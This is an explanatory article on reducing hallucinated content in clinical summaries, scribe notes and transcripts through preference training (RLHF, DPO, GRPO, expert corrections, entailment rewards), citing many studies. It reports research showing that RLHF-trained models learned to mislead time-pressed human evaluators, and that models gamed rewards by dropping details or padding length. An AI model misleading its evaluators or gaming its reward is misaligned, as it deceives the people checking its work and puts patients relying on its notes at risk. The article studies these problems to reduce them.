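# Using human feedback and reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinated content in specialist summaries and transcripts

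## What is hallucinated content, and how does preference training work?

Hallucinated content is text in a model's output that its source (a document, an image or a recording) contradicts or does not support. Language models produce it when they summarise hospital records, describe X-rays or transcribe speech, and it often reads as smoothly as the accurate text around it. One remedy is to train the model further on judgements of its outputs, so that it becomes more likely to keep to the source. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that get a higher score, using a scoring system that developers derive from human judgements.

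In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to experiments in 2017 in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari video games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. It is now one stage of "post-training", which turns a model that has only learned to continue text into one that follows instructions.

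### A faulty note

Consider an invented telephone consultation. A woman of 58 rings her doctor about a cough that has lasted three weeks. She brings up yellow phlegm and gets breathless on the stairs. She takes 5 mg of ramipril a day for high blood pressure, and penicillin once gave her a rash. The doctor prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, and tells her to ring again if she is no better in a week. An AI scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, produces this:

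> Three-week productive cough. Denies breathlessness. Non-smoker. Hypertension, on ramipril 5 mg daily. Chest clear. Doxycycline prescribed; review in one week if no improvement.

"Denies breathlessness" contradicts the recording. "Non-smoker" is unsupported because nobody mentioned smoking. "Chest clear" is also unsupported, and it describes an examination that no doctor can perform over the telephone. The missing penicillin rash is an omission, which means the output leaves out something important in the source.

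Commercial tools make mistakes like these. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three scribes on 142 consultations and found that two of them recorded physical examinations in the notes of telephone calls. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. Other errors clustered in allergies, medication and invented patient identities.

The distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it comes from work on news summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the document. They called distortions of the document's material "intrinsic" and additions from outside it "extrinsic", and *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) applies both terms to medical notes. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024),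 in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, used the plainer labels "unsupported", "contradicted" and "incorrect" facts. In 100 model-written summaries, they found far more additions than contradictions, which made up only 7 of the 114 faults their two annotators marked.

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to allow inference. If a patient mentions high blood pressure and the note reads "hypertension", few people would call that an invention. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. By contrast, *AgenticSum* (2026), which uses a language model to mark unsupported passages in clinical summaries, counts any statement that needs inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge as unsupported. Clinicians can be just as strict. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician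 Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a model combined a patient's altered mental state with a history of cirrhosis and wrote hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Neither doctor on the call had named it. The raters marked it as a hallucination, although they did not report such inferences as inaccurate. The choice of standard greatly affects error counts. Fox and colleagues found that the instruction they gave reviewers affected the number of confirmed faults far more than who was on the panel.

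Faithfulness is agreement between an output and its source, whether or not the source is true. The patient may well be a non-smoker, in which case the sentence in her note is true but unfaithful. If she misremembered her dose and the packet reads 10 mg, then "ramipril 5 mg" is faithful but false. Maynez and colleagues found true but unfaithful content in a model's summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. They were willing to accept such additions when they are correct and improve the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they checked were wrong, which makes accepting such additions look risky. They are harder still to defend in a clinical note, because the next doctor will read "non-smoker" as something the patient reported.

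Omission needs its own definition because a check for faithfulness cannot catch it. A note containing only "Three-week productive cough" would be perfectly faithful. Maynez and colleagues saw the same loophole in automatic scoring, where a system could score well by copying a document's first sentence, which the document always supports. Most definitions therefore add a test of importance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) counts a finding, diagnosis, medication, allergy, warning sign or instruction about when to seek help as omitted if it appears in the transcript, matters to the patient's care and is missing from the note. It also prints the instructions for an automatic faithfulness judge in commercial use, which tell the judge not to flag omissions, so it would pass over the missing penicillin rash.

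Some researchers measure both faults against a human-written reference text instead of the source. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines hallucination as clinical information that the reference neither contains nor implies. This approach is convenient, but it means that a fact the model correctly reports from the source counts as a hallucination if the reference's author left it out.

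### Summaries and transcripts

A summary has to select and rephrase, so there are many acceptable notes for one consultation, and even careful judges differ over which is best. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of the pairs.

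A recording has essentially one correct transcript, apart from differences in how numerals, punctuation and hesitations are written. A program can therefore align a model's transcript with a human one and count the differences, which is how word error rate works. Invented speech counts as inserted words. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations in transcripts as bursts of insertions that resemble the audio in neither meaning nor sound.

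Because of this difference, a fixed rule can score a transcript during training, but a person, or a substitute for one, has to judge whether a summary's rephrasing has gone too far. An AI scribe that works from a transcript depends on both tasks, so errors can carry over from one to the other. If the transcription step invents a sentence, the note can repeat it, matching the transcript but misreporting the conversation.

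### Why imitation can teach invention

Developers usually adapt a model to a specialist task by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They pair sources with human-written outputs and adjust the model until those outputs become more probable. For a source $x$ and a reference text $y$ made of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

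Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability the model gives to $y_t$ given $x$ and those earlier tokens. All logarithms are natural.

No term in this sum depends on whether the source supports $y_t$. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing one synonym over another. It also rewards the model for reproducing every reference text, including poor ones.

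The reference texts are often the problem, because they contain facts that the source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine the human-written summaries of 500 BBC articles, and in 76.9% of them all three marked at least one word as hallucinated. The journalists had written each summary as an introduction to the article, and introductions include facts that the article then doesn't repeat. Hegselmann and colleagues found the same problem in 100 sets of discharge instructions written by doctors at a Boston hospital. They compared the instructions with the section of the record describing the patient's stay and counted 286 unsupported or contradicted facts. The doctors knew more than that section contained. Some facts were elsewhere in the record, some had changed just before discharge, and some had never been written down.

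A model trained on such pairs can learn the doctor's habit of adding facts that are missing from the transcript, but not the knowledge behind them, because that knowledge is not in its input. If the doctor who wrote the reference note for the cough consultation remembered that the patient had never smoked, the model learns from that pair to include a smoking status in its notes even when the transcript doesn't mention one.

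Hegselmann and colleagues tested this explanation by manually removing or replacing the unsupported facts in the 100 doctor-written texts, then fine-tuning the model Llama 2 70B once on the originals and once on the edited versions. On 20 unseen cases, the average number of hallucinations per summary fell from 2.60 to 1.55, while the number of missing key facts barely changed (3.77 and 3.73). The sample is small and the counts vary considerably between summaries, but the comparison is well controlled because only the training texts changed.

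More recent models show the same weakness. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used notes from the same hospital database. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries before fine-tuning and 57 after fine-tuning on clinician-written references. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8, but contradicted facts barely changed (8 to 7). This pattern would be expected if the references teach a model to add unsupported details. Clinicians also rated the summaries as more fluent after fine-tuning (4.53, up from 4.05), despite the additional hallucinations.

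Flawed references are only part of the cause. In the BBC experiment, the models distorted the article's content in 17% to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7.4% of the journalists' summaries.

### From comparisons to a reward

In preference training, the model learns from a judgement about two or more texts, usually ones it has written itself, rather than from a single text to copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard pipeline in the notation that most later papers follow.

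Despite its faults, SFT comes first because the model must write passable summaries before comparing them is useful. Developers keep a fixed copy of this model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then generate two outputs for the same source, and an annotator picks the better one. This gives a preference pair, made up of the preferred output $y_w$ ("winner") and the rejected output $y_l$ ("loser"). For the cough consultation, $y_l$ might be the note above and $y_w$ a draft without "Non-smoker". Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 such comparisons of summaries.

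A choice between two texts is not yet a number that training can raise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r^*(x, y)$ and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

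The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring output an 88% chance. The formula makes the strong assumption that a single score can capture accuracy, coverage, length and style. A fluent output with invented content can therefore score higher than an accurate but awkward one if annotators tend to favour fluency.

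Developers next train a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, to estimate the hidden score. Typically it is a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss falls as the reward model puts more distance between the outputs that people chose and those they turned down.

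In the last stage the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the outputs that the current model $\pi_\theta$ writes for sources in the data. The second penalizes differences from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs from the current model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output whose log-probability has risen by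 20 since the start of training loses 2 points of reward.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of writing. It also keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, because its scores mean little on outputs unlike those. The optimisation needs reinforcement learning because an output is a series of discrete choices between tokens, and ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through such choices. The traditional algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict future reward.

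### Training directly on pairs: DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, and that solution lets them write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities: up to a term that depends only on the source, it equals $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Two outputs for one source share the extra term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

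$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the change in the preferred output's log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected output $y_l$. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times how much more the model has moved towards the preferred output than towards the rejected one. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

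At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so $\Delta_w$, $\Delta_l$ and the margin are all 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and an update raises the log-probability of the preferred summary by 2 and lowers that of the rejected summary by 3. The preferred summary is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss falls to 0.474.

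This pair also now has less influence on the model. Rafailov and colleagues show that training weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the negative of its margin. In this example, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.378. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight.

However, the loss depends only on the gap. If the preferred summary falls by 1 and the rejected one falls by 6, the margin and loss are the same, so DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred summary less likely than it was before training. The effect of training also depends on where the two texts differ. If the drafts of the cough note are identical up to the word "Non-smoker", their shared opening cancels out, and training acts on the invented phrase and what follows it. If the drafts also differ in length or tone, the model learns from those differences too.

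### Scoring a group of outputs: GRPO

DPO learns from a fixed stock of pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, returns to reinforcement learning with fresh outputs but drops PPO's second network. For each source the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, and a reward model or a rule gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

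$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative ones less likely. It caps the effect of any one update, and it subtracts a KL penalty as before.

If four drafts of the cough note contain 0, 1, 1 and 3 unsupported statements, and the reward is minus that number, the mean reward is −1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.09. The advantages are then about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Training makes both drafts with one unsupported statement slightly more likely, because they score above the group's low average. In the basic version, every token of a draft receives the same advantage, so the accurate sentences in the worst draft become less likely along with its three unsupported statements. If all four drafts contain the same number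 of unsupported statements, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about faithfulness from the group.

Shivakumar and colleagues applied GRPO to speech recognition and also tried two later variants, one without the KL penalty and one that does not divide by the standard deviation.

### What counts as human feedback

These formulas don't require a person to have chosen $y_w$ or assigned $r_i$, and the meaning of RLHF has broadened accordingly. Lambert observes that people now commonly use the name for several overlapping approaches, including DPO, even though DPO involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

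Human feedback originally meant comparisons made by people, as with the paired summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. It can also be a correction, where an expert edits a draft and the edited text becomes the preferred half of a pair. In speech recognition, it may be a reference transcript. Shivakumar and colleagues describe their training as RLHF because people wrote the transcripts that a rule uses to count the model's errors, although nobody compared or rated the model's outputs. Their system would fit at least as well in Lambert's separate category for training on rewards that a program can verify.

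An automatic judge can replace the person. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes the annotators in the standard RLHF pipeline as either humans or language models. Seethakantha and colleagues make their pairs with a detector, a program that marks statements the source does not support. The model revises its summary in response to the marks, and the revision counts as preferred over the first draft. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, have no person or program check the summaries against the documents. One model summarises each document twice, once by searching for a highly probable wording and once by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. They label the first summary as preferred because earlier work had found such summaries more faithful on average.

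## Do human preferences favour faithful summaries?

Training on human comparisons can reduce hallucination only if the people comparing outputs tend to choose the faithful one. The method doesn't guarantee this, because each choice also reflects coverage, clarity and style.

### The Reddit experiments

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the writer. They hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them and gave them regular feedback. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labellers were to give more weight to those near the top, but had no fixed rules for trading one against another. Accuracy, third on the list, meant that the summary contained the same information as the post.

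A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by PPO on these preferences, beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size did so in 43%. To find out what had improved, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Any unsupported or contradictory statement, however small, limited a summary's accuracy score to 5. The preference-trained models did better than the SFT models on all four scales, by the widest margin on coverage. A model's overall score also closely tracked its coverage score.

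The labelers favoured accuracy, but they favoured fuller summaries more. Length explained about a third of the gap between the larger preference-trained model and its SFT counterpart. The reward model gave length even more weight than the labelers did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 63% of the time.

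In one comparison, four of seven labelers preferred a summary that covered more but contained an error to one that was entirely accurate. A woman had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and worried about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. The inaccurate summary said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said, and also mentioned her worries about the bridal party. The accurate one mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 4–3 split gives the inaccurate summary a lead of $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29 points. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often labelers make such choices.

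Labelers could also mark summaries down for invented content. To the researchers' surprise, labelers preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written highlights. In 20 of the 143 cases the researchers examined, the opening sentences scored at least 3 points higher than the highlights. Ten of those 20 highlights contained information missing from the article, and the labelers had given them lower scores for it. Thirteen of the 20 left out a key point.

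### Preferences without people

Choi and colleagues tested how training on these human preferences affects faithfulness. They compared versions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts. Two were trained on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, one with PPO and one with DPO. A third was trained with DPO on automatically generated pairs, in which a summary found by beam search is preferred to a randomly sampled one. Beam search keeps several promising partial summaries at each step (six in this study) and returns the most probable summary it finds, whereas greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time.

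The table gives each version's AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary, and the share of posts the version summarised.

| Training | AlignScore, beam search | Posts answered | AlignScore, greedy decoding | Posts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.21 | 81.2% | 83.54 | 99.4% |
| PPO on human preferences | 83.10 | 100.0% | 75.88 | 100.0% |
| DPO on human preferences | 88.12 | 98.3% | 82.55 | 99.8% |
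| DPO on pairs made without people | 91.61 | 99.9% | 86.82 | 99.9% |

With beam search, the SFT model failed to answer almost a fifth of the posts, which could have raised its average if the missing posts were hard ones. Greedy decoding largely removes that problem, and the models still rank in the same order. The model trained with PPO on human preferences also scored worst on FactCC, another automatic measure of faithfulness. The small drop after DPO is less certain, because with greedy decoding the DPO model scored slightly higher than SFT on FactCC (54.09 against 53.48).

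In the pairs made without people, the preferred summary is generally more faithful because of how the two are generated. The preferred summary comes from beam search, which sticks to probable wording that tends to stay closer to the source. The rejected one comes from random sampling, which sometimes picks improbable words. The researchers made this much more likely by raising the "temperature", a setting that evens out the probabilities of different tokens, and many of the resulting words have little to do with the post. The preferred summaries had an average AlignScore of 89.19, compared with 24.66 for the rejected ones. Training on these pairs with DPO therefore moves the model away from text that the post doesn't support.

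When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the random summaries were preferred, AlignScore fell to 87.59, below the SFT model. The preferred and rejected summaries also have to differ greatly. Preferring beam-search summaries to greedy-decoding ones, which are often similar, reduced the score to 51.96. This makes the method imprecise for clinical notes, where a typical invention such as "Non-smoker" is fluent and plausible.

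The summaries from Choi and colleagues' model were more faithful but not clearly better overall. In comparisons with the DPO model trained on human preferences, GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred them 50.3% of the time with greedy decoding and 47.3% with beam search. Choi and colleagues suggest that their model may be less fluent.

They also asked ten students to compare 100 pairs of summaries from these two models and choose the one that better covered the post's most important points. They selected pairs in which only one summary scored above 0.5 on AlignScore (here on a scale from 0 to 1), and each model had the higher-scoring summary in half of them. The students chose the summary with the higher faithfulness score in 69 pairs and the one with the lower score in the other 31.

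The comparison with human preferences rests on one small model from 2021, one dataset and a single training run for each method. It measures faithfulness with automatic metrics, which can give higher scores to copied text. When Choi and colleagues repeated their training over three rounds, the summaries became more faithful but copied more of their wording from the posts. The gain over SFT also depended on the model. With beam search on the Reddit posts, AlignScore rose from 87.85 to 92.12 for Mistral-7B, but only from 84.92 to 85.33 for Llama 2 7B, which gained more from further SFT.

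### What raters overlook

Choi and colleagues attribute the weak results of human preferences partly to what annotators overlook, citing *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). In that study, one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, including news summaries, and a separate group marked ten kinds of error in them. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, far more than factual errors or "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information in the request and so covers unfaithful summaries.

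Raters also miss errors, especially in confidently written text. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Assertive texts also received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this doesn't show which caused which. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to score "Chest clear" above a more cautious statement that the doctor did not examine the patient.

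Even people judging faithfulness directly may be too lenient. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow the usual rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries, then compared each summary's human label with the minimum and the mean of its sentence scores. The minimum applies the strict rule, so a ten-sentence note with one invented sentence has a minimum of 0 but a mean of 0.9.

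The human labels matched the mean better for all five judges in two collections and for three of the five in the other two. None of the correlations was strong, so averaging only partly explains the labels. The manual check is easier to interpret. In one collection, all five judges objected to at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, compared with 2% to 14% in the other three. An annotator reviewed a sample of these summaries and confirmed that 61 of the 78 sentences the judges had objected to were unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained on such labels may be similarly lenient, but they did not train any to test this.

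### Clinicians with the recording

Crowdworkers reading news may be poor stand-ins for doctors reading medical notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from a commercial AI scribe with notes that specialist doctors wrote from the same 97 recordings. Two clinicians from the relevant specialty reviewed each pair using the audio and transcript, without knowing who or what had written each note.

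The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes, and rated the AI notes slightly lower for accuracy (3.98 against 4.13 out of 5). Yet they preferred the AI note in 47% of reviews and the doctor's in 39%. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80) and organisation, but much lower for succinctness. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a hospital outpatient trial, found a similar pattern in 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40), despite a slightly lower score for accuracy.

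These totals don't show that clinicians preferred notes with hallucinations, because the AI notes they chose may have contained none. Preferences also varied widely, from an obstetrics reviewer who chose the doctor's note in 88% of cases to a cardiology reviewer who chose the AI's in 70%. Only one doctor wrote the comparison notes for each specialty, so individual writing style may explain some of this variation. At least one author is affiliated with Suki, the company that makes the scribe.

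A clinician may also have good reason to prefer the fuller note. If one note omits a penicillin allergy and the other includes it but adds an unsupported smoking status, the second may well be safer. But a preference pair records only which note the clinician chose, so training on it also makes the model more likely to produce the unsupported smoking status.

### Is human feedback itself at fault?

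These results may reflect the question people answered, their expertise or the time they had, rather than a basic weakness of human feedback. The evidence is strongest for the question. The clinicians in the study by Palm and colleagues noticed the hallucinations and reported them when asked. Their accuracy ratings favoured the doctors' notes, while their overall preferences leaned towards the AI's, so the same reviewers could have supplied two quite different rewards. Fox and colleagues also found that instructions mattered more than the choice of reviewers, which supports this explanation.

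The instructions given to labelers may also affect the trained model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and then on human comparisons of outputs. OpenAI told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why the model hedged even on simple questions. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should come only from the input, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is good evidence that the whole process can reduce hallucination, but GPT-3 had gone through neither stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preferences.

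The gap between Hosking and colleagues and their crowdworkers suggests that expertise helps people find errors. But expertise does not determine how much those errors should count in an overall choice, and the clinicians' preferences show that experts can still put other qualities first. As for time, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people with only three minutes to check an answer against a long passage approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. But one of the experiment's reward models had learned from evaluators with no time limit, so giving annotators longer may not be enough.

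Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained and motivated raters, or several raters for each text. Combining votes reduces random error. In the Reddit data, taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But combining votes can't correct a preference that most raters share, as in the wedding-dress example, where the majority chose the inaccurate summary.

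A more direct solution is to have people judge each statement separately, or to have experts correct marked passages, so that good coverage can't make up for invented content. Automatic judges can do the same at lower cost. Whole sentences may still be too large a unit to judge, since Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had labelled faithful.

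## What decides that a statement is unsupported?

Before training can make "Non-smoker" less likely, a person or a program has to identify it as unsupported. The methods range from expert corrections, which are precise but slow, to scripts that match names almost instantly. The model learns to avoid only the errors that the chosen method detects.

### Corrections instead of rankings

Correcting one output is simpler than ranking two, because the annotator only has to find and fix errors. Yu, Yao and colleagues tried this in *RLHF-V* (2024) with a model that describes images. Annotators rewrote the hallucinated passages in its answers to 1,400 prompts, making an average of 2.65 corrections per answer. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 16% numbers. Each corrected answer and its original formed a preference pair.

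The two halves share most of their wording, so the errors account for nearly all the difference between them. When Yu and colleagues instead trained their model on 2,200 ordinary rankings from another project, it hallucinated about as often as after training on only 200 corrections. The format of the feedback may not explain the whole gap, because the corrections were made to the model's own answers, while the rankings compared answers from a different model.

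On 146 test prompts, people found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original model's answers and 55.5% of the final model's. About half of that improvement came from first fine-tuning the model on human answers to questions about images, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%.

Training on the corrections took less than an hour on eight graphics processors, so the method mainly requires annotators' time. For a clinical note, the annotator would need medical knowledge and access to the recording. This kind of feedback also misses any error the annotator overlooks, and correcting hallucinated passages does not restore omitted content.

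Large language models can make similar edits more cheaply. In *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), Mishra, Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of clinicians to edit summaries of clinical notes. Some edits inserted errors into good summaries, and others corrected a smaller model's drafts. Either way, the texts before and after editing form a preference pair. However, the pairs depend on the editing model's medical knowledge, and errors inserted on request may not resemble those the smaller model makes.

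### Giving the reward model extra facts

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) still used rankings, but they asked crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations about an image and to consider helpfulness only if the answers tied. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000.

The reward model began as a copy of the image model, so like that model it was poor at matching text to images, and it sometimes missed hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it five captions of each image alongside the answer, but withheld them from the model being trained. They also penalised wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, as well as long answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

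Captions leave out much of what an image shows. In one of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer, the trained model describes a photo with a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". It names the airport as George Bush Intercontinental and says the sign gives the airport's name. The reference answer infers only that the photo shows an airport in Houston. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to grade image descriptions automatically. The text annotations were too incomplete for GPT-4 to find hallucinations reliably, so the researchers used human graders instead. The graders found hallucinations in 72.6% of the answers from Sun and colleagues' model, compared with 80.8% for the original LLaVA, an earlier model with the same basic design.

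The method works better when the extra information is complete. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions from compressed records of users' behaviour, while its reward model checks the answers against the full records. The reward covers omissions as well as fabrications. On 1,000 questions, fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and missed or incomplete answers rose slightly.

### Textual entailment

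A source entails a statement if the statement follows from the source. Researchers have long trained classifiers to judge this for pairs of texts, and such a classifier can check a summary without human annotation. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used one as a reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They began with a model fine-tuned to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, using the same kind of data in which Maynez and colleagues had found many unsupported reference summaries.

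Once the model finishes a summary $y$ of an article $x$, the classifier estimates the probability $P$ that the article entails it. The total reward is

$$r(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Before weighting, a summary with $P = 0.9$ scores −0.11 on the first term, and one with $P = 0.1$ scores −2.30.

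The researchers ran the classifier on the whole test set and had three people rate each summary for a sample of 100 articles. Raters had to mark a summary as unsupported if it deviated even slightly. In the table, the weak and strong penalties correspond to $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The two versions also used different sampling temperatures.

| Training | Supported, according to the classifier | Supported, according to raters | Covers the key content, according to raters | Average length (tokens) |
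|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| SFT only on references that pass the classifier | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, the share of supported summaries rose by 31 points according to the classifier and 29 according to the raters, so the improvement appears to be real. But the classifier accepted far more summaries than the raters did, before and after training, and the reward could not correct errors that the classifier missed. Of 39 summaries from the best version that raters judged unsupported, 28 contained a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The classifier had accepted most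 of these additions, possibly because it relied on facts from its own training.

A model can easily raise its entailment score by leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, eventually wrote summaries half as long as the references.

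Copying was less of a problem for the largest model. The share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the average copied stretch was only about one word long. Raters also thought its shorter summaries covered the key content better. That is reassuring for one-sentence news summaries, but a time or place left out of a discharge note could be what the next doctor needs.

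Entailment also compares well with human preferences as a source of reward. On Reddit posts, the classifier accepted 99.4% of the summaries from the entailment-trained model and 94.6% of those from the model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. The entailment-trained model also scored higher on a separate metric based on question answering (77.6 against 74.2). However, the two summarisers were built on different underlying models, and nobody rated these summaries by hand.

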